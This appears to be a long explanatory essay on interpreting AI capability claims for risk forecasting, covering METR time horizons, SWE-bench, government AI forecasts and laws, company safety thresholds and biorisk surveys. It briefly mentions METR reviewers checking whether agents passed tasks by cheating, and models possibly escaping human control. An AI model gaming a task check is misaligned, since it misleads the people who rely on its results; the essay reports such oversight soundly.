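Even a fix that passes the tests legitimately may not be good enough to use. METR researchers found in March 2026 that the maintainers of these projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed. This doesn't show that half of the fixes were useless, because the models had no chance to revise them after hearing the maintainers' objections, as a human programmer could have. Still, "solves 80 percent of real software problems" is a much stronger claim than "passes the tests on 80 percent of them".

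The decline of SWE-bench Verified also matters for risk forecasts, because OpenAI tracks and forecasts progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The top score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9 percent. A forecaster who concluded from this that AI progress was slowing would have misread the score, which was held down by the limits of the benchmark.

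### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that he marked a problem "open" when he personally did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. "Found solutions" could describe either a literature search or a discovery, but "previously unsolved" was false. The search was useful, since some of the papers were obscure enough that Bloom had missed them.

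Soon afterwards, in January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help, and nobody found an earlier solution in the literature. By November AI had helped to prove the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, both far more important than any problem in Weil's post. OpenAI published its local smoothing proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

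After Weil's post, it was better to ask who had checked an AI company's claim about mathematics than to ignore all such claims. Someone who ignored them all would have been badly wrong within three months. Bloom quickly refuted Weil, and a proof in Lean lets anyone rule out a mistaken step without trusting the company.

### Thirty hours of autonomous work

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had observed the model staying focused for "more than 30 hours" on complex tasks. Press reports said that in one run the model wrote about 11,000 lines of code for a workplace chat program. METR estimated the same model's time horizon at about 1 hour 53 minutes, with a plausible range from 50 minutes to nearly 4 hours.

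Thirty hours is about sixteen times METR's figure, but the two do not conflict. Anthropic counted how long the model ran, while METR estimated how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that the model completes about half the time.

METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its current procedure, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has five main steps:

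1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
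3. An AI agent tries each task six times. Reviewers then check suspicious runs, in case the agent passed by cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100 percent success for very short tasks and falls towards zero as tasks get longer.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the 50 percent horizon. The length at which it crosses 80 percent is the 80 percent horizon.

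Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours. Its odds of success (successes per failure) are then 1 on 16-hour tasks and 4 on 3-hour tasks. On METR's curve, the odds shrink by the same factor each time the task doubles in length, so these two points determine the whole curve. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, the odds are (16/*t*)^0.83, where 0.83 is log 4 divided by log(16/3). For a 30-hour task, they are (16/30)^0.83, or about 0.59, which gives a success rate of 0.59/1.59, or 37 percent.

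| Time a person would need | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99 percent |
| 1 hour | 91 percent |
| 3 hours | 80 percent |
| 8 hours | 64 percent |
| 16 hours | 50 percent |
| 30 hours | 37 percent |
| 160 hours, or about a month of work | 13 percent |

A company could say this model "can do 16-hour tasks" or "can do month-long tasks", since it sometimes succeeds at tasks of either length. But for a customer who needs 99 percent reliability, the same curve gives a task length of only about four minutes. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

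Sonnet 4.5 had a much shorter horizon. If its curve was equally steep, it would have completed about 9 percent of tasks that take a person 30 hours. Anthropic could therefore have seen one 30-hour project succeed even if most failed. It did not publish how many long runs it had tried, how many had succeeded, or how long a programmer would have needed for the same work.

Running time is a poor substitute for that information. An agent that spends 30 hours repeating itself on a two-hour problem runs longer than one that solves it in ten minutes. Running time can also understate an agent's work. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so 30 productive hours could amount to more than a hundred hours of human work. On its weak reading, Anthropic's statement meant that the model had once kept going for 30 hours without losing track of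 its goal. That was still progress, since Anthropic had reported about seven hours for Claude Opus 4 four months earlier.

### Time horizons in 2026

| Model | When METR added it | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | About 1 hour 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
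| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The trend is steep, but the latest values are very uncertain. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and it has often had to guess how long people would take on them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of them. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

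Small changes in method can also change time horizon estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new set of tasks in January raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and for Opus 4.5 by 11 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

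Outside analysts have found the rate of growth more dependable than the horizons themselves. METR's first paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months, and METR's later data suggest they have doubled about every four months since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the times people took on the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

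Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that extend the trend should give the early increases less weight.

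METR has sometimes been unable to set an upper limit on the abilities of the newest models. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which did too well for the results to establish a limit. The model still occasionally misread detailed instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure in a more open-ended research task. METR (2026) then judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

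METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, because the people and agents it tests both start without an employee's background knowledge. A time horizon could mislead people most about work that is harder to check. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, and on test design, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

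Naam (2026) made a harsher criticism the next day in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing projections based on METR's chart with AI companies' records of their own employees' work. For the best models on September 1, Naam puts the projected 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times the estimate from Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

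The gap is real, but these ratios exaggerate the problem with METR's measurements. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, and it is well beyond the range METR considers reliable. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have little to do with a task's length, such as those caused by an unclear request or an impossible task.

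The results that OpenAI published for its own agents in October show that the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. A logistic curve through its figures for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure, but a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's 16 hours for Mythos Preview is roughly seven times that, partly because OpenAI's figures count only tasks that agents finished without help.

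## Government speeches and strategies: the European Commission and others

Unlike companies, which can test their own models before describing them, politicians usually have to rely on what other people tell them about AI, and they rarely name a source. On May 20, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), made a forecast about AI in a speech at the EU's annual budget conference. She said that when governments negotiated the EU's current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

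### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen had spoken about machine reasoning before, but more cautiously.

| Speech | Capability | Whose forecast | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Machines that can reason" | "Some say" | 2028, though others disagreed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Models that "approach human reasoning" | "Some expect" | February 2026 |
| Budget conference, May 2025 | AI that can "approach human reasoning" | "We expect" | End of 2026 |

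At Bletchley Park, in *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), von der Leyen admitted that she did not know how close such machines were. In Paris, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she gave a date but attributed it to other people. Three months later, she presented the forecast as the Commission's own. She also moved the deadline from February 2026, a year after the Paris speech, to December 31, 2026, the latest date that "next year" allows. The ten extra months might justify a little more confidence, but she did not explain why she now shared an expectation she had earlier only reported.

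The word "approach" makes the forecast vague. It could mean only that AI will get better at reasoning, or that AI will be almost as good as people at every kind of reasoning. "Human reasoning" is also vague, because it could mean the reasoning of an average adult or that of a leading mathematician.

The comparison with 2050 is also hard to check, because von der Leyen gave no source for that date. The date resembles those AI researchers used to give for a much more demanding milestone. In a 2016 survey led by the researcher Katja Grace, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the Commission's 2050 came from forecasts of that kind, von der Leyen was comparing an old date for when AI would match people with a new date for when it would approach them. Part of the 24-year difference would then come from a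 lower standard rather than from faster progress.

### What the forecast had to do with the budget

Von der Leyen wanted the EU's next budget, for 2028 to 2034, to be more flexible. Governments had assigned 90 percent of the current €1.2 trillion budget from the start, and less than 4 percent of it was flexible. She cited AI as a change that nobody had planned for, then turned to storms, floods and heatwaves. Strupczewski (2025), in *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues*, described the speech as the start of the EU's most acrimonious debate, which sets rich countries against poorer ones and farming against new technology.

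Her argument hardly depends on whether the forecast was right. If expectations about AI can move by 24 years within one budget period, the EU has a reason to keep some money in reserve, whichever date is wrong. The forecast matters much more to decisions about how much to spend on AI itself. In Paris, von der Leyen had announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, three quarters of it pledged by investors and industry. Anyone deciding how fast to build the data centres would want to know what AI should be able to do by 2026, and they could not learn that from the phrase "approach human reasoning".

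### The Commission's sources and the scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the forecast. The answer took about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission cited professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people. Three were chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

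Seventy-three scientists from Europe and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement on November 10, 2025, as MLex reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). More than 200 had signed within days. *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, a post by the blogger peberanek, quotes the opening of their letter, which calls her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and attributes it to the three executives' "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories feared the Commission would become less able to judge the claims of companies it was supposed to regulate.

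The passage about the Commission's sources leaves out Bengio, who had no AI product to sell and was well known for warning about the technology's dangers. Including him makes it harder to argue that the forecast was only marketing. But one professor's view is not an independent review, and the Commission may not have relied on it when writing the speech. L'Indipendente reports that the disclosure contained a link to an address associated with ChatGPT. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used AI without saying so. If an official asked a chatbot to find support for the forecast, the Commission may have found the listed sources after it had already accepted the claim.

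The executives' financial interest is a good reason to discount what they said, but not to ignore it. Amodei's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was detailed enough for an outsider to dispute point by point. Rejecting it because he runs an AI company would repeat the cynical forecaster's mistake in the junior-lawyer example.

A forecaster should also avoid counting the same opinion twice. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes von der Leyen's statement as an example of how openly senior European policymakers now discuss AI approaching human-level capabilities. That is a fair description of what politicians say, but if she was repeating Amodei, Altman and Huang, her statement is not a fourth forecast and adds no new information about the technology. Negele and colleagues based their own estimate, that AGI will plausibly arrive between 2030 and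 2040 or possibly earlier, on other evidence.

People who retold the forecast often made it stronger. MLex summarised it as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning by the next year, and Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem*, also replaced "approach" with "reach". Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, turned it into a statement about AI that surpasses humans, although von der Leyen had not mentioned superintelligence in the speech.

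### The Commission's reply

RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year. This was a reasonable correction, since approaching that level does not mean reaching it. The spokesperson then made a further claim: "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested."

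This claim is much weaker than the one in the speech. It would be true even if the expected date had moved only from 2050 to 2045. It also has no deadline, so nobody could show at the end of 2026 that it had failed. The spokesperson added that responsible planning "is not guessing the future", but saying that something will happen "already next year" is such a guess. The Commission replaced the forecast with a claim that few people would dispute, rather than defending or withdrawing the forecast.

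### Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

In mathematics, AI did more than approach human reasoning. It earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad two months after the speech and four months before the letter. In the autumn of 2026, it produced proofs at a level of reasoning that very few people have ever reached.

AI's reasoning is less impressive when answers are hard to check, as the Princeton-led test of research agents and METR's tasks on philosophical arguments showed. Negele and colleagues call this unevenness a "jagged frontier". Their examples from 2025 include models that excelled at hard examinations but could fail to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo, and Anthropic's Claude, which could not reliably run a small vending-machine business.

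AI therefore still falls short of the strong reading, that it would come close to people at every kind of reasoning. But "approach" doesn't normally mean that much. If the forecast meant that AI would match capable people on many hard reasoning problems, it came true before the end of 2026, and arguably before the scientists signed their letter. Von der Leyen's forecast was probably accurate. The scientists have a better case that it was unscientific, even if it came true, because she did not define it or offer any evidence for it.

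The letter's claim was no easier to test. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* reports that the scientists stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Whether that was true depends on what counts as support. The Olympiad results and METR's time horizons were data about reasoning, though neither proved that progress would continue. The scientists also contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast about technology.

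The two sides may also have meant different things by "reasoning". The word could refer to results, in which case a system that produces a correct and original proof has reasoned, or to a process like the one in a human mind. Under the second meaning, a signatory could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still deny that AI was any closer to human reasoning. No test score would settle that disagreement, and neither the speech nor the opening of the letter makes clear which meaning is intended.

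A test would have helped with the first meaning. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, could have commissioned several hundred new problems in mathematics, law, planning and everyday physics, kept them secret, and paid 100 graduates to attempt them. "Approaching human reasoning" could then have meant scoring at least 90 percent of the graduates' average in every subject, so that a high score in mathematics could not make up for a low one in planning. Von der Leyen and the signatories could each have published a probability that AI would reach that threshold by December 31, 2026.

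The Commission now consults a panel of outside specialists. The Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes the panel's first meeting, which assessed where the technology was heading. Von der Leyen's language is still loose. In June 2026 she described AI as developing exponentially, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. "Exponentially" has a precise mathematical meaning, but the claim can't be checked unless the speaker names the quantity that is growing.

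In September von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier", as Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*. To pace something can mean to keep up with it or to control its speed. The Commission's summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), refers to helping the leading laboratories with their efforts to pace the frontier. Those laboratories are already at the frontier, so she probably meant controlling its speed.

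### National strategies

Many more people work on a policy document than on a speech, but the wording is similar. In the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". "Towards" is as flexible as "approach", since any improvement could count. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, object that the phrase turns speculation into policy, and make the same complaint about German minister Karsten Wildberger's statement that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. A forecaster can infer from the Commission's plan that European officials took AGI seriously enough to mention it in a strategy, but the plan is not good evidence about when AGI will arrive.

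China's State Council set AI capability targets with deadlines in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, and paired each with a target for the size of the core AI industry.

| Year | AI capability | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | More than 400 billion yuan |
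| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world overall | More than 1 trillion yuan |

Whether China met the 2020 capability target depends on the measure. China overtook the United States that year in its share of citations to AI journal articles, according to Stanford University's AI Index. But OpenAI published GPT-3 the same year, and no Chinese laboratory announced a language model of similar size until 2021. The 2025 target was easier because it called for only "some" world-leading technologies and applications, and a single technology and a few applications would arguably be enough. The 2030 target includes becoming an AI innovation centre, which English translations call either "the world's primary" centre or "a major" one. China could be a major centre while the United States stayed ahead.

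The industry targets depend on which businesses count as core, though they look more exact. The consultancy iResearch put the industry at about 151 billion yuan in 2020, just enough to meet the target, while a Chinese government institute put it at about 303 billion.

The Chinese plan is useful evidence of where the government intended to direct money and officials' attention. It is much less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do, because "leading" describes a country's rank. China could take the lead because it advanced quickly or because other countries slowed down. The plan also sets goals, like the British and American ones for driverless vehicles, and a government may set a goal it does not expect to meet.

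The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists its three pillars as accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The plan describes a race for global dominance but does not define what would count as winning. The part most relevant to risk forecasters is its warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with building weapons. The plan gives no probability for these risks and does not define "near future", which could mean one year or ten.

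A forecaster can learn more from the administration's plans. It issued executive orders to speed up permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI technology. If those policies work, companies will have more computing power and more customers, which is a reason to expect somewhat faster progress. The forecaster would still need separate evidence about how much the extra computing power will improve AI capability.

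The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and published in January 2025, infers future AI capability from growth in computing power. It estimates that developers trained the leading models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and expects similar growth by 2029. If progress continues at this rate, the plan says, AI should by then be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security.

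The computing forecast is testable once someone specifies which models to compare. The choice matters, because Epoch AI's estimate that training computation was growing four to five times a year implies growth of only about 1,000 to 3,000 times over five years. The conclusion about economic performance is much harder to test, because AI could be a "dominant factor" either by doing most office work or by attracting heavy investment in data centres. The plan also recommends expanding the government's own computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. Anyone with the figures can check whether that happens, but the target doesn't cover what AI will do with the added capacity.

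### How laws identify the most capable models

A government that wants to regulate powerful AI has to decide which models to cover. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

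This definition depends on rank, much like China's targets. If every developer's models became twice as capable overnight, the same models would still be the most advanced. The phrase therefore gives a forecaster no information about whether a model can design a virus or break into a power company. The standard also changes over time, since a model among the most advanced in 2023 may be far behind in 2026.

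To make the definition usable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold.

Computation is much easier to measure than capability, but the two can come apart. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's active parameters (the internal numbers it uses for each piece of text) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. For two models from 2024, this gives:

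- **Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:** 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold.
- **DeepSeek-V3, from China:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold.

DeepSeek reported that its model did better than Meta's on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the computation. The law would presume high-impact capabilities in Meta's model but not in DeepSeek's.

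If a company announces that its new model is over the EU threshold, a forecaster learns the minimum computation used to train it and can roughly estimate the cost. That was informative when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, since very few models had passed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 that had. The count is still a reasonable measure of how many developers can afford large training runs, but it would leave out a small model with dangerous abilities.

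The United States has moved from a computing threshold to a capability test. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the later EU figure. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, he ordered the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). A model that meets the standard becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government invites its developer to provide access up to 30 days before release.

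This test is closer to what a risk forecaster wants to know than the amount of computation is, because whether a model qualifies depends on how good it is at hacking, regardless of its size. But the order does not contain the test. The classified benchmarks and the accompanying voluntary framework determine which models the order covers in practice, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out. The White House finished the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

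"Covered frontier model" may therefore be an exact term to the officials who run the benchmarks but a vague one to everyone else. A forecaster who learns that a new model is covered can reasonably infer that government testers found its cyber capabilities advanced by their own standard. The forecaster can't tell whether "advanced" means finding known flaws in old software or breaking into a well-defended bank. An increase in the number of covered models would also be ambiguous, because the testers could have lowered the standard without telling anyone. And the forecaster would learn little from the label about biological weapons or whether a model might escape human control, since the order's benchmarks concern cyber capabilities.

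Later in June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, ICTbusiness reported. Such an order hurts an American company and works against the government's own aim of winning a race in AI, so officials were unlikely to issue it merely to sound impressive. The order is therefore better evidence than a speech or a label that they considered the models dangerous, although it doesn't show how dangerous the models were or whether the officials' tests were any good.

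## Company safety thresholds and forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for capabilities the company considers dangerous and describes the precautions it plans to take when a model reaches them. All three frameworks cover help with biological weapons. If a company announces that its model has reached one of these thresholds, how much this should change a forecast of the risk of a human-caused epidemic depends on the wording of the threshold and on how sure the company had to be before it acted.

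### How the companies word their thresholds

| Threshold | Whom the AI would help | What it would do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace the scarce specialists it would need to develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |
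| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give "meaningful" help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without people |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Provide "uplift" that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |

The first two rows paraphrase Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the next two paraphrase OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind adopted its wording in September 2025. In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

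Anthropic's first threshold and OpenAI's High level look almost the same, but neither company quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful". In an invented example, 10 in 1,000 beginners would succeed at a dangerous task without AI and 15 in 1,000 with it. That is a 50 percent increase in successes but an increase of only half a percentage point in the success rate, so two careful people could disagree about whether the help was significant.

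The answer also depends on what the beginners would have had without the model. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from arguing that each new model adds only a little to the one before.

Anthropic explains some of its vague terms in footnotes. A "well-resourced" team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and the "small number" of specialists means hundreds. But Anthropic admits that it cannot specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often. Tests can become outdated quickly, as SWE-bench Verified did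 within two years. Without prespecified tests, however, outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement. Google similarly concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Companies can also change their thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic's second threshold covered AI that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by a moderately resourced state. Anthropic revised the threshold again on May 26, 2026, to match more closely the threat it had in mind. Two weeks later, it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, fell below the revised threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which comes close to what the 2025 threshold described.

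### What a company asserts when it "cannot rule out" a capability

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included AI classifiers that monitor conversations and block help with weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but it thought the model was close enough to needing them that it could not rule the risk out. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

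Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could keep the ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model would therefore get the stricter protections if it clearly had a dangerous capability or if testers were unsure whether it did.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It treated the system as High risk for biology under its framework, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives had warned in June that upcoming models would soon reach this level.

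Such precautions can make sense even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose that stricter protections would cost a company 1 unit, in engineering work and lost customers, and would prevent 50 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The company should add them whenever the chance of danger is above 2 percent. A company that says "We cannot rule it out" could then put that chance at 3 percent or 90 percent. A forecaster who takes the phrase to mean that the model has the capability makes the same mistake as the credulous forecaster in the junior-lawyer example.

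The statement is still some evidence, because Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only three months earlier. Precautions are also more convincing when the company sacrifices something to take them. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, which made it much less useful to biologists.

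| Date | Model and threshold | Company's position | Finding or precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, biological and similar weapons | Had not determined whether it needed ASL-3 | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, non-novel weapons | Treated as having the capability, though hard to say "with full confidence" | Precaution, with evidence pointing towards the capability |
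| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Below the threshold, but less clearly than earlier models | Uncertain finding that the capability is absent, plus new precautions |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, Critical in hacking | "Cannot rule out" | Precaution |

None of these is a firm finding that a model has crossed a threshold. The closest is Anthropic's position on Mythos 5 and non-novel weapons, because Anthropic's tests were consistent with the model giving information specific enough to save even experts substantial time. The last row is about cybersecurity, so someone forecasting epidemics should not count it as a warning about biology. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

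Precautions can even reduce what outsiders learn. Anthropic says in the system card that once protections are in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall view of the risk. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it leaves forecasters without information they need about what the model can do.

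### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The thresholds describe capabilities, not the probability of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked people to connect the two. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

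The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. Participants then forecast the risk again, assuming that AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to troubleshoot virology experiments. That assumption raised the median expert's forecast to 1.5 percent. The superforecasters' results were similar.

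Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. FRI then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI with five teams. FRI's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team in April 2025, within months of the survey. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

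FRI could show that the forecasters were wrong by at least five years because its study named a test and a score to beat. If it had asked about "expert-level AI in biology" instead, participants could have responded to o3's result by saying they had meant an AI that could run a laboratory, and nobody could have shown that their view of current AI was out of date.

Judging by these forecasts, participants must also have thought the condition was unlikely to be met. Someone who held both median views, a risk of 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passed the test by early 2026, could have given AI at most a 20 percent chance of passing by then. A 20 percent chance of a 1.5 percent risk already accounts for the full 0.3 percent, even if there were no risk when AI failed. When o3 passed, this person's own forecasts implied a risk of 1.5 percent.

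But it was also reasonable to decide that the test was easier than it had seemed. Someone who expects AI to pass in 2032 may be imagining the AI of 2032, with many other abilities that would help an attacker. If a model passes in 2025 without those abilities, its score is less alarming. The experts' other answers suggest that many treated the test as a sign of broader progress. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25 percent, slightly below the forecast for a high test score. The two conditions differ in other ways, and the gap may be noise, but a test score should not normally be more worrying than the real-world ability it is supposed to indicate.

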